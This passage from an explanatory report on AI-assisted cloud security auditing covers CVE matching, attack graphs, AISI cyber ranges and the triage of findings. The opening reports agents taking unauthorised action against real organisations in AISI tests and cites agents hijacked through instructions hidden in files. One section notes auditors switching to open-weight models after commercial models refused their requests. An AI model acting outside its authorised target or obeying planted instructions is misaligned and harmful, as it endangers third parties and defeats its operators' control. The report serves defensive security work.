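Agents may also act outside the agreed target. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a separate cyber test in July 2026, in which agents had open internet access and some safeguards were disabled. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI found no resulting harm and said its own setup choices had partly enabled the behaviour. Better models may not solve this problem. In AISI's later simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than OpenAI's previous models.

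An outsider might also take control of the agent, for example by hiding instructions in a file it will read. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) found that most hijacking attempts succeeded against agents with real tools for managing cloud systems, which is a strong reason to give an auditing agent few permissions.

### Conditions for running an agent on real systems

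The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *10 questions to ask when using AI models to find vulnerabilities* (2026) in May. The centre asks organisations to consider their goal and whether AI is the best way to reach it, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*. Finding weaknesses can make security worse if a team has no process for managing and fixing them. Most organisations still gain more from installing updates and controlling access than from hunting zero-days. According to the guidance, a US government catalogue of exploited flaws recorded about 400 new ones in 2025, of which only around 40 were zero-days when first exploited.

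The guidance also covers the risks of the search itself. An organisation should know where the model runs, what permissions it has and whether it can access the production environment. If another company hosts the model, the organisation should also find out where and for how long that company stores the data, and which country's laws apply.

The UK guidance recommends starting with the systems that outsiders can reach, but AISI started inside, with a researcher's access. New Zealand's NCSC advises organisations to assume that an intruder will eventually get in, which is a reason to start inside. A company that has not checked its internet-facing systems recently should still begin there, because an attacker can try them without a stolen login. A test from inside then shows how much damage one stolen login could do.

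The owner of the systems has to agree to any test beforehand. *Agentic Security* (2026), whose authors run their own AI penetration-testing platform, requires written authorisation that names the target and argues that the model cannot be the last line of defence. A network rule that blocks every address outside the online shop's tenant works even if the model ignores an instruction to stay inside it, and an account without delete permission prevents deletions whatever the model tries. New Zealand's NCSC similarly recommends running the AI in a sandbox, with an account that has only the permissions it needs.

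AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the July incident and resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October. By then it had tightened internet access, started monitoring each test as it runs and reassessed how it designs the tests. Live monitoring is just as useful in a company's audit, because someone can stop the agent before a mistake spreads.

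Passwords that the agent finds during a test need their own rule, because one from the online shop's logs might open a supplier's system, which the shop has no right to test. The researchers in Markovic's account therefore want a record of each credential before an agent tries it, showing where it came from, who owns it, when it expires and which target the agent may use it on. They also want the testing system to reverse every change the agent makes, and someone to check whether the clean-up worked, because a model's own report should not be the only evidence that its action succeeded.

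The strictest safeguard is to have a person approve every action, as AISI's security researcher did. The supervised probe still found the same five-step path as the autonomous agent. Approving every action takes up a skilled person's time, which is easiest to justify on production systems, where a wrong action would affect real users.

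## Checking systems against public vulnerability descriptions

An auditor finds the online shop's outdated web component by comparing the tenant's installed software with the flaws described in CVE entries and vendors' security notices.

### What a description contains

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical example, an entry for Tutor LMS, a WordPress add-on. The entry names the product and lists every version up to and including 2.7.0 as affected. It describes the flaw as a missing permission check that lets people who have not logged in add, change or delete data. Software makers' notices often also give the first fixed version.

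An auditor who reads the entry knows what to look for and roughly how much damage to expect, but the entry does not identify the faulty functions or explain how an attacker would use them. Zhu and colleagues write that such descriptions are "often brief and high-level". Like base severity scores, they also do not reflect where the software is installed.

The inventory can be harder to get right than the list of flaws. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, reports in *State of Cloud Security* (2026) that the average cloud application uses 149 outside libraries. More than half are included only because another library needs them, so the shop's developers may never have heard of the one with the flaw.

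Version numbers can also be misleading. Linux distributors such as Ubuntu keep their own copies of the kernel, the core of the operating system, and add fixes to them separately, so a kernel with an old version number may already have a particular fix. Adding a fix often takes dozens of days, and sometimes more than half a year, according to *Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026), so a system with every available update may still lack it.

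### Listed, reachable and shown to work

A match between the two lists shows only that the public record lists the shop's version as affected. An attacker may not be able to reach the faulty code, because the shop may never use that part of the component or may block outsiders from it. The auditor has to check this in the configuration and on the running system. To show that the flaw can be exploited there, the auditor needs a proof of concept that succeeds against the shop's own installation or an exact copy. A failed attempt is weaker evidence, because a more skilled attacker might succeed.

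The number of vulnerabilities shown to be exploitable can be much smaller than the number listed. Anthropic gave 100 CVE entries for the Linux kernel to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had restricted to selected partners. The model judged 40 of the flaws potentially exploitable and built working attacks for more than half of those, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS*. The model's judgement does not prove the other 60 harmless, and an attack that works in a laboratory may be impossible in a particular company's cloud. When Datadog (2025) accounted for how and where software was running, it considered only 18% of critical vulnerabilities worth prioritising.

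A proof of concept can also succeed for the wrong reason. In one of Zhu and colleagues' tests, an agent received a description of a flaw in a payroll program and got in through a different one. To guard against this in their tests on the Firefox browser, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, 2026) ran each attack on the software before and after the fix, and counted it only if it worked on the old version and failed on the new one. An auditor with a staging copy can run the same check.

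### The SemiAnalysis audit of GPU clouds

SemiAnalysis sells research on the AI hardware industry and rates GPU clouds in a ranking called ClusterMAX. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports what SemiAnalysis staff found when they tested 32 clusters from 25 providers between April and July 2026. In earlier rounds, the staff had mostly checked whether software was up to date. This time they did full security audits, free of charge.

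The auditors relied on their experience with these systems, public descriptions of flaws (some more than three years old), and a large token budget for current models. They also interviewed providers and customers about how the clouds were designed. They worked from a customer's account, so they were testing the provider's own layer, which most tenants have to take on trust.

The auditors could see information about other tenants through open management networks, poorly separated networks and storage, and badly configured monitoring dashboards. One provider's dashboard showed someone else's machine. The auditors reported this, then found that the dashboard's credential gave access to the logs and measurements of every tenant, including banks, telecoms companies and a national intelligence agency.

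The exposed data included how busy the processors were, the names of projects and the number of requests to AI models. A competitor or spy could learn a good deal from this, although the published list does not include the tenants' own files. At another provider, the auditors could see 532 machine names and connection points on a shared high-speed network, including some that belonged to other customers, and they stopped the test at that point. At a third, they could find 80 machines, although they had rented only four.

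The auditors tested for a 2025 flaw in the Nvidia software that gives containers access to its processors. A fix was available, but at several providers their test program still got out of its container and took full control of the virtual machine around it. They did not try to break out of the virtual machine. Their summary also mentions escapes from virtual machines, but this container escape is the only one they describe in detail.

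One provider's tenants shared the software that controls the cluster, which the software's maker advises against. The installed version was more than two years out of date, and the network rules meant to keep tenants apart were not working properly. The auditors identified three possible ways into another tenant and built a demonstration of one in an afternoon. The provider gave them a second account, and they ran code in it from their first, so the demonstration did not touch a real customer's account.

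Another tenant on that cluster sold access to AI models. An intruder who used the same weakness might have read customers' prompts or altered the replies. The provider fixed the problem after several months of reminders, mainly by updating the control software and following its maker's advice.

Many of these findings are misconfigurations, and no CVE entry would have led the auditors to the over-powerful dashboard credential. Public descriptions mattered more for the container escapes and the outdated control software. In other cases, the only evidence of a flaw was the software version. One low-rated provider ran a version of Docker, a popular program for running containers, that was listed as affected by a serious flaw. The auditors also saw other tenants' servers that might have had a known flaw, but they did not test for it because they had no such server of their own.

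The version checks could also give different results within one company. Microsoft Azure passed all four checks in one comparison, but in two environments its Nvidia driver was older than the recommended minimum.

The auditors reported their findings to all the providers and gave them 90 days to act. Every provider acted in time, although for some fixes the auditors had only the provider's written confirmation. When a provider responded slowly or with hostility, the auditors told its customers and investors.

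### What the audit shows about models

Nanos and colleagues do not report which findings came from a model and which from the staff's knowledge. Some of the work needed no model. SemiAnalysis offers a free program that compares installed versions with a table of recommended minimums, and it finishes in minutes.

The models' role is clearest in the demonstrations. Staff wrote most of the demonstration code by hand or with help from the open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4, in part because the leading commercial models refused many of their requests. DeepSeek V4 sometimes produced demonstrations that did not work, so the auditors had GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, check the results. They thank "/goal", apparently a command for a coding agent, for the attack between their two accounts. This suggests a model saved them time there, but they do not estimate how much.

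The article also doesn't report how many of the 25 providers had each weakness, how many suspected problems proved false, or how many tokens and how much staff time the work took. SemiAnalysis could have measured the models' contribution by having equally experienced staff audit some of the clusters without the models.

SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in the results, since alarming findings attract subscribers and a ranking is worth more if providers differ widely. But the providers' repairs are good evidence that many of the problems were real. The auditors call the vulnerabilities "dead simple" and say they developed nothing novel. Their work is strong evidence that some GPU clouds neglect basic security, but it shows little about how much models help an experienced auditor.

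### Experiments with and without the description

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled experiment to measure how much public descriptions help an agent exploit vulnerabilities. The agent, running GPT-4, attacked 15 vulnerabilities, first with their descriptions and then without them. It exploited 87% with the descriptions and 7%, or one of the 15, without them, counting a success if any of five attempts worked. A single attempt with the description succeeded 40% of the time.

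Without the description, the agent still identified the right flaw in five of the 15 cases but could exploit only one of them, so finding the flaw was not its only difficulty. GPT-3.5 and eight open-weight models could not exploit any of the 15 even with the description.

CVE-Bench repeated the comparison in 2025 with 40 critical flaws in web applications and three agents running GPT-4o. The agents exploited up to 25% of the flaws when given the descriptions and up to 13% without them. However, the paper's introduction gives 13% as the best result with the descriptions, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

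One of the three agents, AutoGPT, did better without the description. Zhu and colleagues found that without it, the agent could pick an easier flaw than the one described. An auditor who only works through a list of known flaws might miss an easier one in the same program, so there is good reason to let an agent do some searching on its own.

Experiments from 2026 often supply the patch, the code change that fixes a flaw. Comparing the code before and after the change reveals roughly where the mistake was. Pu and colleagues gave an agent running GPT-5.1 Codex Max the patches for 100 flaws in the Linux kernel. It reproduced 56 of them, at an average of about $4 and 19 minutes per case. Repeated attempts raised the total to 64. Reproducing a flaw meant crashing the system, which proves that the agent reached the mistake but not that an attacker could take control.

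Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic tested both stages. For 18 Firefox flaws, they supplied the patch, the name of the affected component and the severity rating, but not the public description. For 21 flaws in Windows, whose source code is secret, they supplied the program before and after the fix, along with Microsoft's description. The table gives the results for Mythos Preview, their strongest model.

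| Experiment | Information supplied | Flaws | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Description | 15 | 13 working attacks |
| Fang and colleagues | None | 15 | 1 working attack |
| Zhu and colleagues | Description | 40 | Working attacks on up to 25% |
| Zhu and colleagues | None | 40 | Working attacks on up to 13% |
| Pu and colleagues | Patch | 100 | 56 crashes in one run |
| Xiao and colleagues, Firefox | Patch, component, severity | 18 | 14 crashes, 8 working attacks |
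| Xiao and colleagues, Windows | Old and new program, description | 21 | 18 crashes, 8 working attacks |

The eight Windows attacks cost about $2,000 each. On Firefox, Anthropic's public model Opus 4.8 produced 11 crashes but only two working attacks, so the models differed most in turning crashes into attacks. The Firefox tests used the part of the browser that runs websites' code, without the rest of the browser's defences, so an attack on a real user would take more work.

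The rows are hard to compare because the software and the tasks differ. Neither 2026 study reports results for the same cases with all the information withheld, so we can't tell from them whether newer models still depend on descriptions as heavily as GPT-4 did. The dependence has probably weakened. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed evidence from more than 50,000 sources and concluded that agents can now find real vulnerabilities in a program without being told where to look. Descriptions and patches would still save such an agent time.

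Microsoft's descriptions also say how likely it thinks attackers are to exploit each flaw. Microsoft rated 14 of the 21 as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview caused crashes with 13 of those. An auditor should therefore be cautious about dismissing a flaw because the vendor thinks it is unlikely to be exploited.

### Disclosure and embargoes

Attackers and defenders get a public description at the same time, and attackers may get a patch first. The fixes Xiao and colleagues studied appeared in Mozilla's public source code for Firefox a median of 19 days before users received them in a release, and Mythos Preview completed its first attack in under an hour.

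Coordinated disclosure is meant to give defenders a head start. Whoever finds a flaw reports it privately and typically gives the maker 90 days to release a fix before publishing the details. Some makers also run embargo programmes, in which they tell selected customers about a flaw before it becomes public. Nanos and colleagues advise GPU clouds to join Nvidia's programme so that they have time to prepare updates. They also criticise AMD for holding one researcher to a 124-day embargo.

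Keeping a flaw secret helps only until someone else finds it. Lbath and colleagues cite an older estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days in a year. That figure may be far too low now that everyone uses the same few models. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a programming language for websites, within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the embargo ended. Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any bug found with a language model as public.

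Nanos and colleagues suggest that this could make embargo programmes irrelevant, yet they also advise joining one. A few days' notice can still help a provider, even if some attackers already know about the flaw. But the provider should not assume that an embargoed flaw is safe to leave until the announcement.

Defenders have little time to check their systems after a vulnerability is published. The security company Rapid7 tracked 43 newly exploited serious flaws in the third quarter of 2026, according to *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026). Attacks began an average of three days after disclosure. Attackers could exploit 34 of the flaws without a login or any action by a user.

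It is less clear that attackers have become faster. Google's researchers attribute this year's rise in exploited flaws to quicker attacks. Lbath and colleagues measured the delay between a flaw's CVE entry and its addition to the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws. Among flaws added within 90 days, the median delay was two to five days in every year since 2022, with no trend. The catalogue records when officials had reliable evidence, so it could miss earlier attacks.

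### More entries and a growing backlog

Nanos and colleagues expected to find a jump in CVE entries as people used models to search for flaws. They counted entries per quarter for five products that GPU clouds depend on, including Kubernetes, Docker and Nvidia's driver, and found no rise. Entries for the Linux kernel showed no statistically significant change either.

Among the organisations Nanos and colleagues compared, the one clear exception was members of Project Glasswing, who published significantly more entries than a comparison group. The project gives selected organisations access to Anthropic's restricted models to secure their software. The researchers warn that members have a reason to advertise their fixes, and that many other tests the researchers tried found no effect. Separate figures from VulnCheck support the result for at least one member, Apache, which maintains widely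 used open-source software and whose entries rose by more than 170%. Nanos and colleagues also saw a surge in entries for Nvidia's and AMD's AI software, but thought heavier use and frequent changes were a simpler explanation than AI bug-hunting.

Other data already showed the general rise they could not find. By late July, the US National Vulnerability Database had recorded 45,207 flaws in 2026, close to its total for all of 2025, according to Carrier Management (2026). Epoch AI, a research organisation, counted serious flaws reported by 21 large software producers and found that the June count was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly count before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April.

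The increase has continued since the article appeared, and the year's total passed 100,000 in November. Lbath and colleagues found increases at about two thirds of the largest issuers. Nanos and colleagues' conclusion, based on a handful of products, is therefore out of date, although it may still hold for those products.

*CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (jgamblin, 2026) attributes more than half of the growth in published entries in early 2026 to GitHub, where many developers share code, cataloguing existing open-source flaws more fully. The rise therefore does not measure how much more dangerous software has become. Lbath and colleagues found that 2.4 to 2.8% of entries in each quarter of 2026 credit an AI system. The true share must be higher, since most entries name no tool. Attackers have used few of the new flaws so far. In the first half of 2026, published entries rose 45% on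 the previous six months, while known exploited ones rose 10%, according to VulnCheck figures reported by The Next Web. Attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI.

The new entries add work for anyone who checks a cloud against them. Datadog found that the median cloud service had four unfixed high or critical vulnerabilities in February 2026 and 16 in November. *Cloud Vulnerabilities Surge Fourfold in Less Than a Year* (Muncaster, 2026) instead dates the first figure to May and reports 14 for June, which would mean that most of the increase came within about a month.

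The number of publicly described vulnerabilities in a service can rise from four to 16 without anyone changing the service, because researchers have described flaws that were already in its libraries. Datadog treats the increase as a rise in real risk, which is partly right because attackers can read the new descriptions too. However, its count does not show how many of the 16 are reachable. The count also covers only third-party libraries in applications that use one of Datadog's security products, so companies with no such tool may be worse off.

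Many companies had a backlog of unfixed vulnerabilities before this year's surge. Datadog (2026) reported in February that 87% of organisations were running software with at least one known exploitable vulnerability. Lbath and colleagues cite a Verizon finding that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of known exploited flaws in 2025. Nanos and colleagues found that only a handful of the GPU clouds had an automated system for following security notices. Most of the others updated on a fixed schedule, monthly or less often. A fix released at a random point in a monthly cycle waits about 15 days on average to be installed, five times as long as the average attacker takes in Rapid7's figures.

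Sometimes no patch is available because the software's maker has a backlog of flaws to fix. By early November, Anthropic had sent 3,216 reports of flaws directly to outside maintainers, who had fixed 165 of them. Some reports were probably too recent for a fix, and others may have been wrong or minor. An organization running the software can still protect itself from an unfixed flaw by switching off the affected feature or blocking outside access to it.

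Installing every update immediately carries a different risk. Attackers sometimes hijack a popular library and publish a malicious version, and Datadog found that 60% of organisations were running library versions less than a day old. Datadog recommends a short wait because other users usually discover a hijacked library within hours, while Lbath and colleagues recommend applying updates by default. An organisation can follow both recommendations by waiting about a day before installing routine updates, and by having someone check and install a fix sooner when attackers are already using the flaw.

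## Connecting small weaknesses into an attack path

A team that cannot fix everything at once usually starts with the highest severity ratings, but each rating applies to a single weakness, and an intruder can combine several. The five-step path that AISI found on its own platform combined weaknesses in this way. A route between tenants can too, like the one SemiAnalysis demonstrated on a cluster with outdated control software and faulty network rules.

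Clouds are prone to small weaknesses that combine into an attack path because their services are set up to accept one another's requests. A company may let a storage service, a login service and an outside supplier's program exchange requests, and each permission may look reasonable to the team that granted it. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out that connecting services across providers can create routes to extra permissions that exist only in the system as a whole. An auditor who checks the services one at a time could approve all of them and miss the route.

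### Attack graphs

An attack graph maps these combinations. Each point is a state of access, such as being able to run code on the web server, and each link is a weakness that lets an intruder move from one state to another. An attack path is a route along the links from the intruder's starting point to something worth protecting.

Suppose an outsider (O) wants to read the online shop's customer records (R). It would help to run code on the web server (W), be logged in as a contractor (C), or control a program that produces the monthly sales report (P). An audit has found six weaknesses.

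| Link | Weakness | Routes left if the shop removes it |
|---|---|---|
| O to W | The web server has an outdated component | 1 |
| O to C | Contractors log in with only a password | 2 |
| W to C | A log on the web server contains a contractor's password | 2 |
| W to P | The web server may change the report program | 2 |
| C to P | Contractors may change the report program | 1 |
| P to R | The report program can read customer records as well as sales totals | 0 |

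The three routes are O-W-P-R, O-C-P-R and O-W-C-P-R. All of them end with the link from P to R, which is the report program's access to customer records. The program needs only the sales totals, so the shop can close every route by removing that access, without losing anything.

A scanner would probably rate this weakness below the outdated component because no outsider can use it directly. But if the shop fixed only the outdated component, an intruder could still get in through a contractor's login. The shop should eventually fix all six weaknesses, since someone who controls the report program could falsify the accounts even without seeing a customer record.

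In real graphs, some steps need two things, such as a password and a network connection, and the graph has to record that both are necessary. If the routes don't all share a link, a program can look for the smallest or cheapest set of links whose removal closes every route. The more serious limit is that the graph contains only the weaknesses someone has found. If the shop's backups also hold customer records and nobody has listed them, removing the link from P to R will make the records seem safer than they are.

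### Tools that search a model of the permissions

Ordinary software can search the permissions part of such a graph exhaustively. TAC, the AWS detector that Hu, Khurshid and two colleagues built, uses its 219 templates to find where permissions could pass from one entity to another. Each template names two kinds of entity, such as a group and a user, and the operations that open a link between them. A link is open if permissions already pass along it and closed if someone must first perform one of those operations.

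A(e) is the set of permissions that entity e holds. For each open link from d to e, TAC replaces A(e) with A(e) ∪ A(d), so e keeps its own permissions and gains d's. Once permissions have spread through the whole configuration, TAC checks whether the entity the attacker controls holds a permission that would open a closed link. If it does, TAC opens the link and spreads the permissions again. It reports privilege escalation if the attacker's entity ends up with the target permission. This process always ends because it only adds permissions, and their number is finite. TAC analysed the largest real configuration in the tests, which had 251 entities and 2,826 permissions, within 40 seconds.

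TAC includes a complete sequence of steps in every report, so it cannot raise a false alarm within its own model. But the reported route could fail in practice if the model leaves out a company-wide limit that would block one of the steps. The tests could not have revealed false alarms, because all 533 test configurations contained a real escalation.

TAC found the privilege escalation in all 533 configurations. The researchers had generated 500 of these with a language model and checked them by hand. Of those 500, PMapper missed 12%, Pacu 20% and Cloudsplaining 26%. All three also missed the escalations in two configurations from real companies, each at least five steps long. Pacu and Cloudsplaining match fixed patterns, and PMapper follows only the links by which users and roles log in as one another, so none of them can trace a long escalation that combines several kinds of step.

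There are only two real cases, though, and the 500 generated ones are not fully independent of the tool. The researchers based them on the same AWS documentation and earlier studies they had used to define TAC's categories and templates, so a technique absent from those sources could be missing from both the tool and its test.

A second version of TAC is for tenants who do not want to show an outside auditor their whole configuration. It works from the entities the tenant discloses and asks whether a particular entity has a particular permission. The tenant can decline to answer. With up to 100 questions, this version missed 27% of the generated escalations, about as many as Cloudsplaining missed with full access. It found both real escalations within 60 questions. A program simulated the tenants' answers, so the results do not account for people who answer wrongly or tire of the questions.

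Both versions need someone to name the attacker's starting point and the target permission. TAC also covers only AWS, and a new AWS service may need new templates. Its model leaves out the initial break-in, so its reconstruction of the Capital One breach starts with the intruder already in control of the server.

### What language models can connect

A language model can use links that nobody has written a template for. The shop's longest route runs through a software flaw, a password in a log and two permissions. A tool like TAC could check the permissions but not the log. A language model with access to the log, the list of installed software and the permission rules could connect all four. It could also use a sentence in a staff manual saying that contractors share one account.

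Unlike TAC, which finds a route whenever one exists in its model, a language model may overlook a route that another run might find. It may also propose a route with a link that does not work, so somebody has to test each link.

Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes running Mythos Preview on more than fifty of the company's own repositories. The model combined low-severity flaws, of the kind that would normally sit unnoticed in a backlog, into a single more serious attack, then wrote and ran code to check that the attack worked.

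Other frontier models in the same scaffold found many of the same flaws. They often explained well why a flaw mattered but stopped without establishing whether an attacker could use it. In Cloudflare's experience, the models differed more in connecting flaws than in finding them. Anthropic saw a similar pattern in its Firefox tests, where its models differed most in turning crashes into working attacks.

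Cloudflare doesn't say how many times the model combined flaws, so it is unclear whether this was routine or rare. The flaws were in program code, so they are indirect evidence about cloud settings. Cloudflare also sells defences against the attacks it describes, but it was testing its own software and had a practical reason to learn which findings were worth fixing.

Cloudflare's agents do best with narrow questions, partly because one agent session can usefully cover only about 0.1% of a 100,000-line repository. But an attack path may cross areas covered by several agents, so Cloudflare also uses an agent that follows a flaw from one repository into others.

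Language models and formal search can also work together. In CHECKMATE, a 2025 system listed by He and colleagues, a language model translates scanners' output into a formal description, and a conventional planning program works from that. The plan can only be as good as the translation. An audit team could divide the work similarly by having a model suggest links, confirming each one with a harmless test, and then using an ordinary program to search the confirmed links for routes. The program would not lose track of a route halfway through, as agents sometimes do.

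### The arithmetic of long chains

Long attack paths are hard even for an agent that is good at each step. Suppose it has a 90% chance of completing each step, every step is necessary, and the steps are independent. Its chance of completing n steps is then 0.9ⁿ, which is 59% for five steps and 3% for 32.

If the agent can retry each failed step once, both tries fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so each step succeeds 99% of the time.

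| Tries allowed per step | 5 steps | 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One | 59% | 3% |
| Two | 95% | 72% |
| Three | over 99% | 97% |

One retry per step therefore makes the 32-step route about 21 times as likely to succeed. This helps explain why a scaffold that detects failures and retries can matter as much as a better model.

The calculation assumes that a second try has the same chance as the first. Suppose instead that the agent always succeeds at nine kinds of step out of ten and never at the tenth. Its average is still 90%, but retries don't help, so its chances stay at 59% and 3%. A retry can also be better than the first try. According to Cloudflare, Mythos Preview reads the result of a failed test, changes its hypothesis and tries again. Retries probably help real agents with careless mistakes but do little for steps they don't know how to do.

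Steps also differ in difficulty. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with a stronger model on a 32-step test until about step 11, then stalled. If the steps had been equally hard, its attempts would have ended at many different points.

Other departures from the assumptions can help or hurt the agent. If the graph has several routes, the agent can go around a step it cannot complete. But it can retry a failed step only if it notices the failure, and agents sometimes mistake a plausible reply for success. Failed attempts may also set off alarms, as repeated attempts to assume credentials did on AISI's platform.

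Compounding can also help the defender. If each step has a 2% chance of triggering an alarm that somebody acts on in time, a five-step attack gets through unnoticed 90% of the time and a 32-step attack only 52% of the time. A short route is therefore more dangerous than a long one, because it gives the agent fewer chances to fail and the defenders fewer chances to notice.

An auditor needs to find a route only once, because engineers can then close it. Even if each attempt has only a 3% chance of success, 20 independent attempts would have about a 46% chance of finding the route at least once. If the attempts all fail at the same hard step, more attempts will not help, and the auditor would do better to try a different model or have a person take over at that step.

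### The Last Ones

AISI's test range The Last Ones measures how far agents get along a route of this length. It simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four subnets (separate sections of the network). The agent has to copy sensitive data from a protected internal database. The route has 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

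AISI reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of that model completed it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt and thought a larger budget would probably have raised the scores.

The latest published results come from the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), last updated in August. By then, four publicly released commercial models had completed the range, and the open-weight Kimi K3 had done so in one of ten attempts. The best success rates were six and seven out of ten, and the most capable US models reached step 28.5 on average. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, ahead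 of Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

Ten attempts are too few to separate models with similar scores. A model that succeeds seven times in ten could have a true success rate anywhere between about 35% and 93%. The difference between three and six successes is also uncertain, but it shows how a small improvement at each step of a long attack could double the number of completed attacks. If all 32 steps were equally hard, a model would need to succeed at each step about 96% of the time to finish three attempts in ten, and about 98% of the time to finish six.

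UK AISI and CAISI note that the network in The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive software, that the agent faces no penalty for setting off alerts, and that its builders deliberately included an attack path. The agent also starts with access to the network. Completing the range therefore shows that a model can attack a small, weakly defended network once someone else has given it access. The retry figures above are more realistic here than they would be in a monitored network, because the agent can keep failing until it uses up its token budget.

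AISI's harder range, Zero Energy, has no planted route, so the agent has to find its own links. GPT-5.6 Sol failed there, despite having the best result on The Last Ones. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 of its runs that finished. Although 12 runs is a small sample, completing all of them makes a true success rate below about 78% unlikely.

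*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the agents formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. A set-up error gave the agents a head start by letting them skip the outermost machines. The error was missed even though a specialist security company helped build the range and the National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design.

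Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but Zorz notes that it was small, with no real users and none of the neglected old systems that most companies have. It also lacked the cloud login services that most organisations now rely on, so it does not test whether an agent can work through a cloud tenant's permissions.

### Zealot's demonstration in a cloud environment

Unit 42's Zealot demonstration in April 2026 tested whether an AI system could connect weaknesses into an attack path. Unit 42 deliberately weakened a Google Cloud environment and gave Zealot a target in it, but no instructions on how to reach it. Zealot succeeded by combining a flaw in a web application with overly generous permissions.

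Unit 42 assigned each of Zealot's specialist agents a subject, such as networks or cloud, instead of a stage of the attack, because attacks do not usually follow a fixed order. When the cloud specialist discovered the connection to a second network, the supervising agent had the network specialist look again, which led to a better route. Unit 42 believes that a fixed sequence of stages would have missed it. Less centralised designs had produced duplicate and conflicting work. Each specialist has access only to its own instructions, so only the supervising agent can connect a weakness in the network with one in the permissions.

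The demonstration is limited because Unit 42 knew there was something to find, and people occasionally had to stop the agents from repeating unproductive steps. Unit 42 does not name the models or say how often Zealot succeeded, and it sells products that protect against such attacks. AISI's five-step path is stronger evidence that agents can connect weaknesses in a real cloud, because nobody had planted it.

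Unit 42's advice to defenders that breaking any single link stalls the whole operation holds if there is only one route. In the shop's graph, five of the six possible repairs would leave at least one route open, and an agent that can go back and look again might find it. A defender should therefore remove a link that all the known routes share, then run the agent again to check for other routes.

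Sometimes the shared link is a software flaw with no fix yet. Cloudflare recommends designing systems so that a flaw in one part does not give an attacker access to the others. In the shop, this would mean running the report program under its own role with limited permissions, on a network that the web server cannot reach. This separation can block an attack path before anyone has discovered the flaw it depends on.

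## Separating serious findings from false and overstated ones

An audit can produce hundreds of findings, and most of them may be false even if the checker is accurate, because dangerous settings are usually rare.

### Base rates

Suppose 10 of a company's 1,000 cloud settings are dangerous. A checker catches 90% of the dangerous settings and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. It reports about 59 findings, of which 9 are real weaknesses and about 50 (5% of 990) are false. Its precision, the share of findings that are real, is only about 15%, although it judges about 95% of the settings correctly.

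The share of settings that are dangerous is called the base rate. The table shows how the same checker performs at three base rates.

| Dangerous settings per 1,000 | Real findings | False findings | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | about 50 | 15% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% |

A benchmark in which half the files contain a weakness can make a checker look much better than it will in a well-run tenant, where weaknesses are rarer. Precision also falls as a company fixes real weaknesses, because the false alarms come back on every run.

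Cutting false alarms raises precision more than catching more dangerous settings does. If the checker caught all 10 dangerous settings, its precision would rise only from 15% to 17%. If it still caught 9 of the 10 but wrongly flagged only 1% of the harmless settings, its precision would rise to 48%.

### False findings and wrong severities

A false finding describes a weakness that does not exist. For example, a scanner that relies on an outdated configuration file might report that an online shop's invoice folder is public when the live folder is private. A true finding can still have the wrong severity. If another folder is public but holds only product photos from the shop's website, the scanner is right that the folder is public but wrong to rate it as high severity.

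The shop can close the false finding and correct the outdated file. It should keep the overstated one on record, because the folder will become dangerous if someone saves invoices in it. People often treat both as false alarms. *Contextualization of Third-Party Cloud Security Findings* (Goldberg and Engelberg, 2026) cites a study in which most of the alarms that security staff regarded as false positives had correctly detected something that was legitimate in their organisation.

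Commercial cloud scanners mostly ignore the environment when they assign a severity. Goldberg and Engelberg looked at 599 rules that had produced 99,073 findings, and each rule gave all of its findings the same severity. Whoever writes a rule must set its severity without knowing whether the flagged machine is running, whether the internet can reach it or what another security product reports about it.

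### Grading 9,967 findings again

In October 2026, Goldberg and Engelberg, who work for the security vendor Sola Security, published a test of how much a finding's severity depends on its environment. An agent regraded 9,967 findings that two commercial platforms had rated high in eight production environments.

The agent can search a map of the environment's resources and permissions, and data from the company's other security products. It first hypothesizes how an attacker could realistically use the weakness. It then gathers evidence, revises the hypothesis if necessary, and assigns a new severity with a record of the evidence. If it runs out of budget before reaching a conclusion, the severity stays the same.

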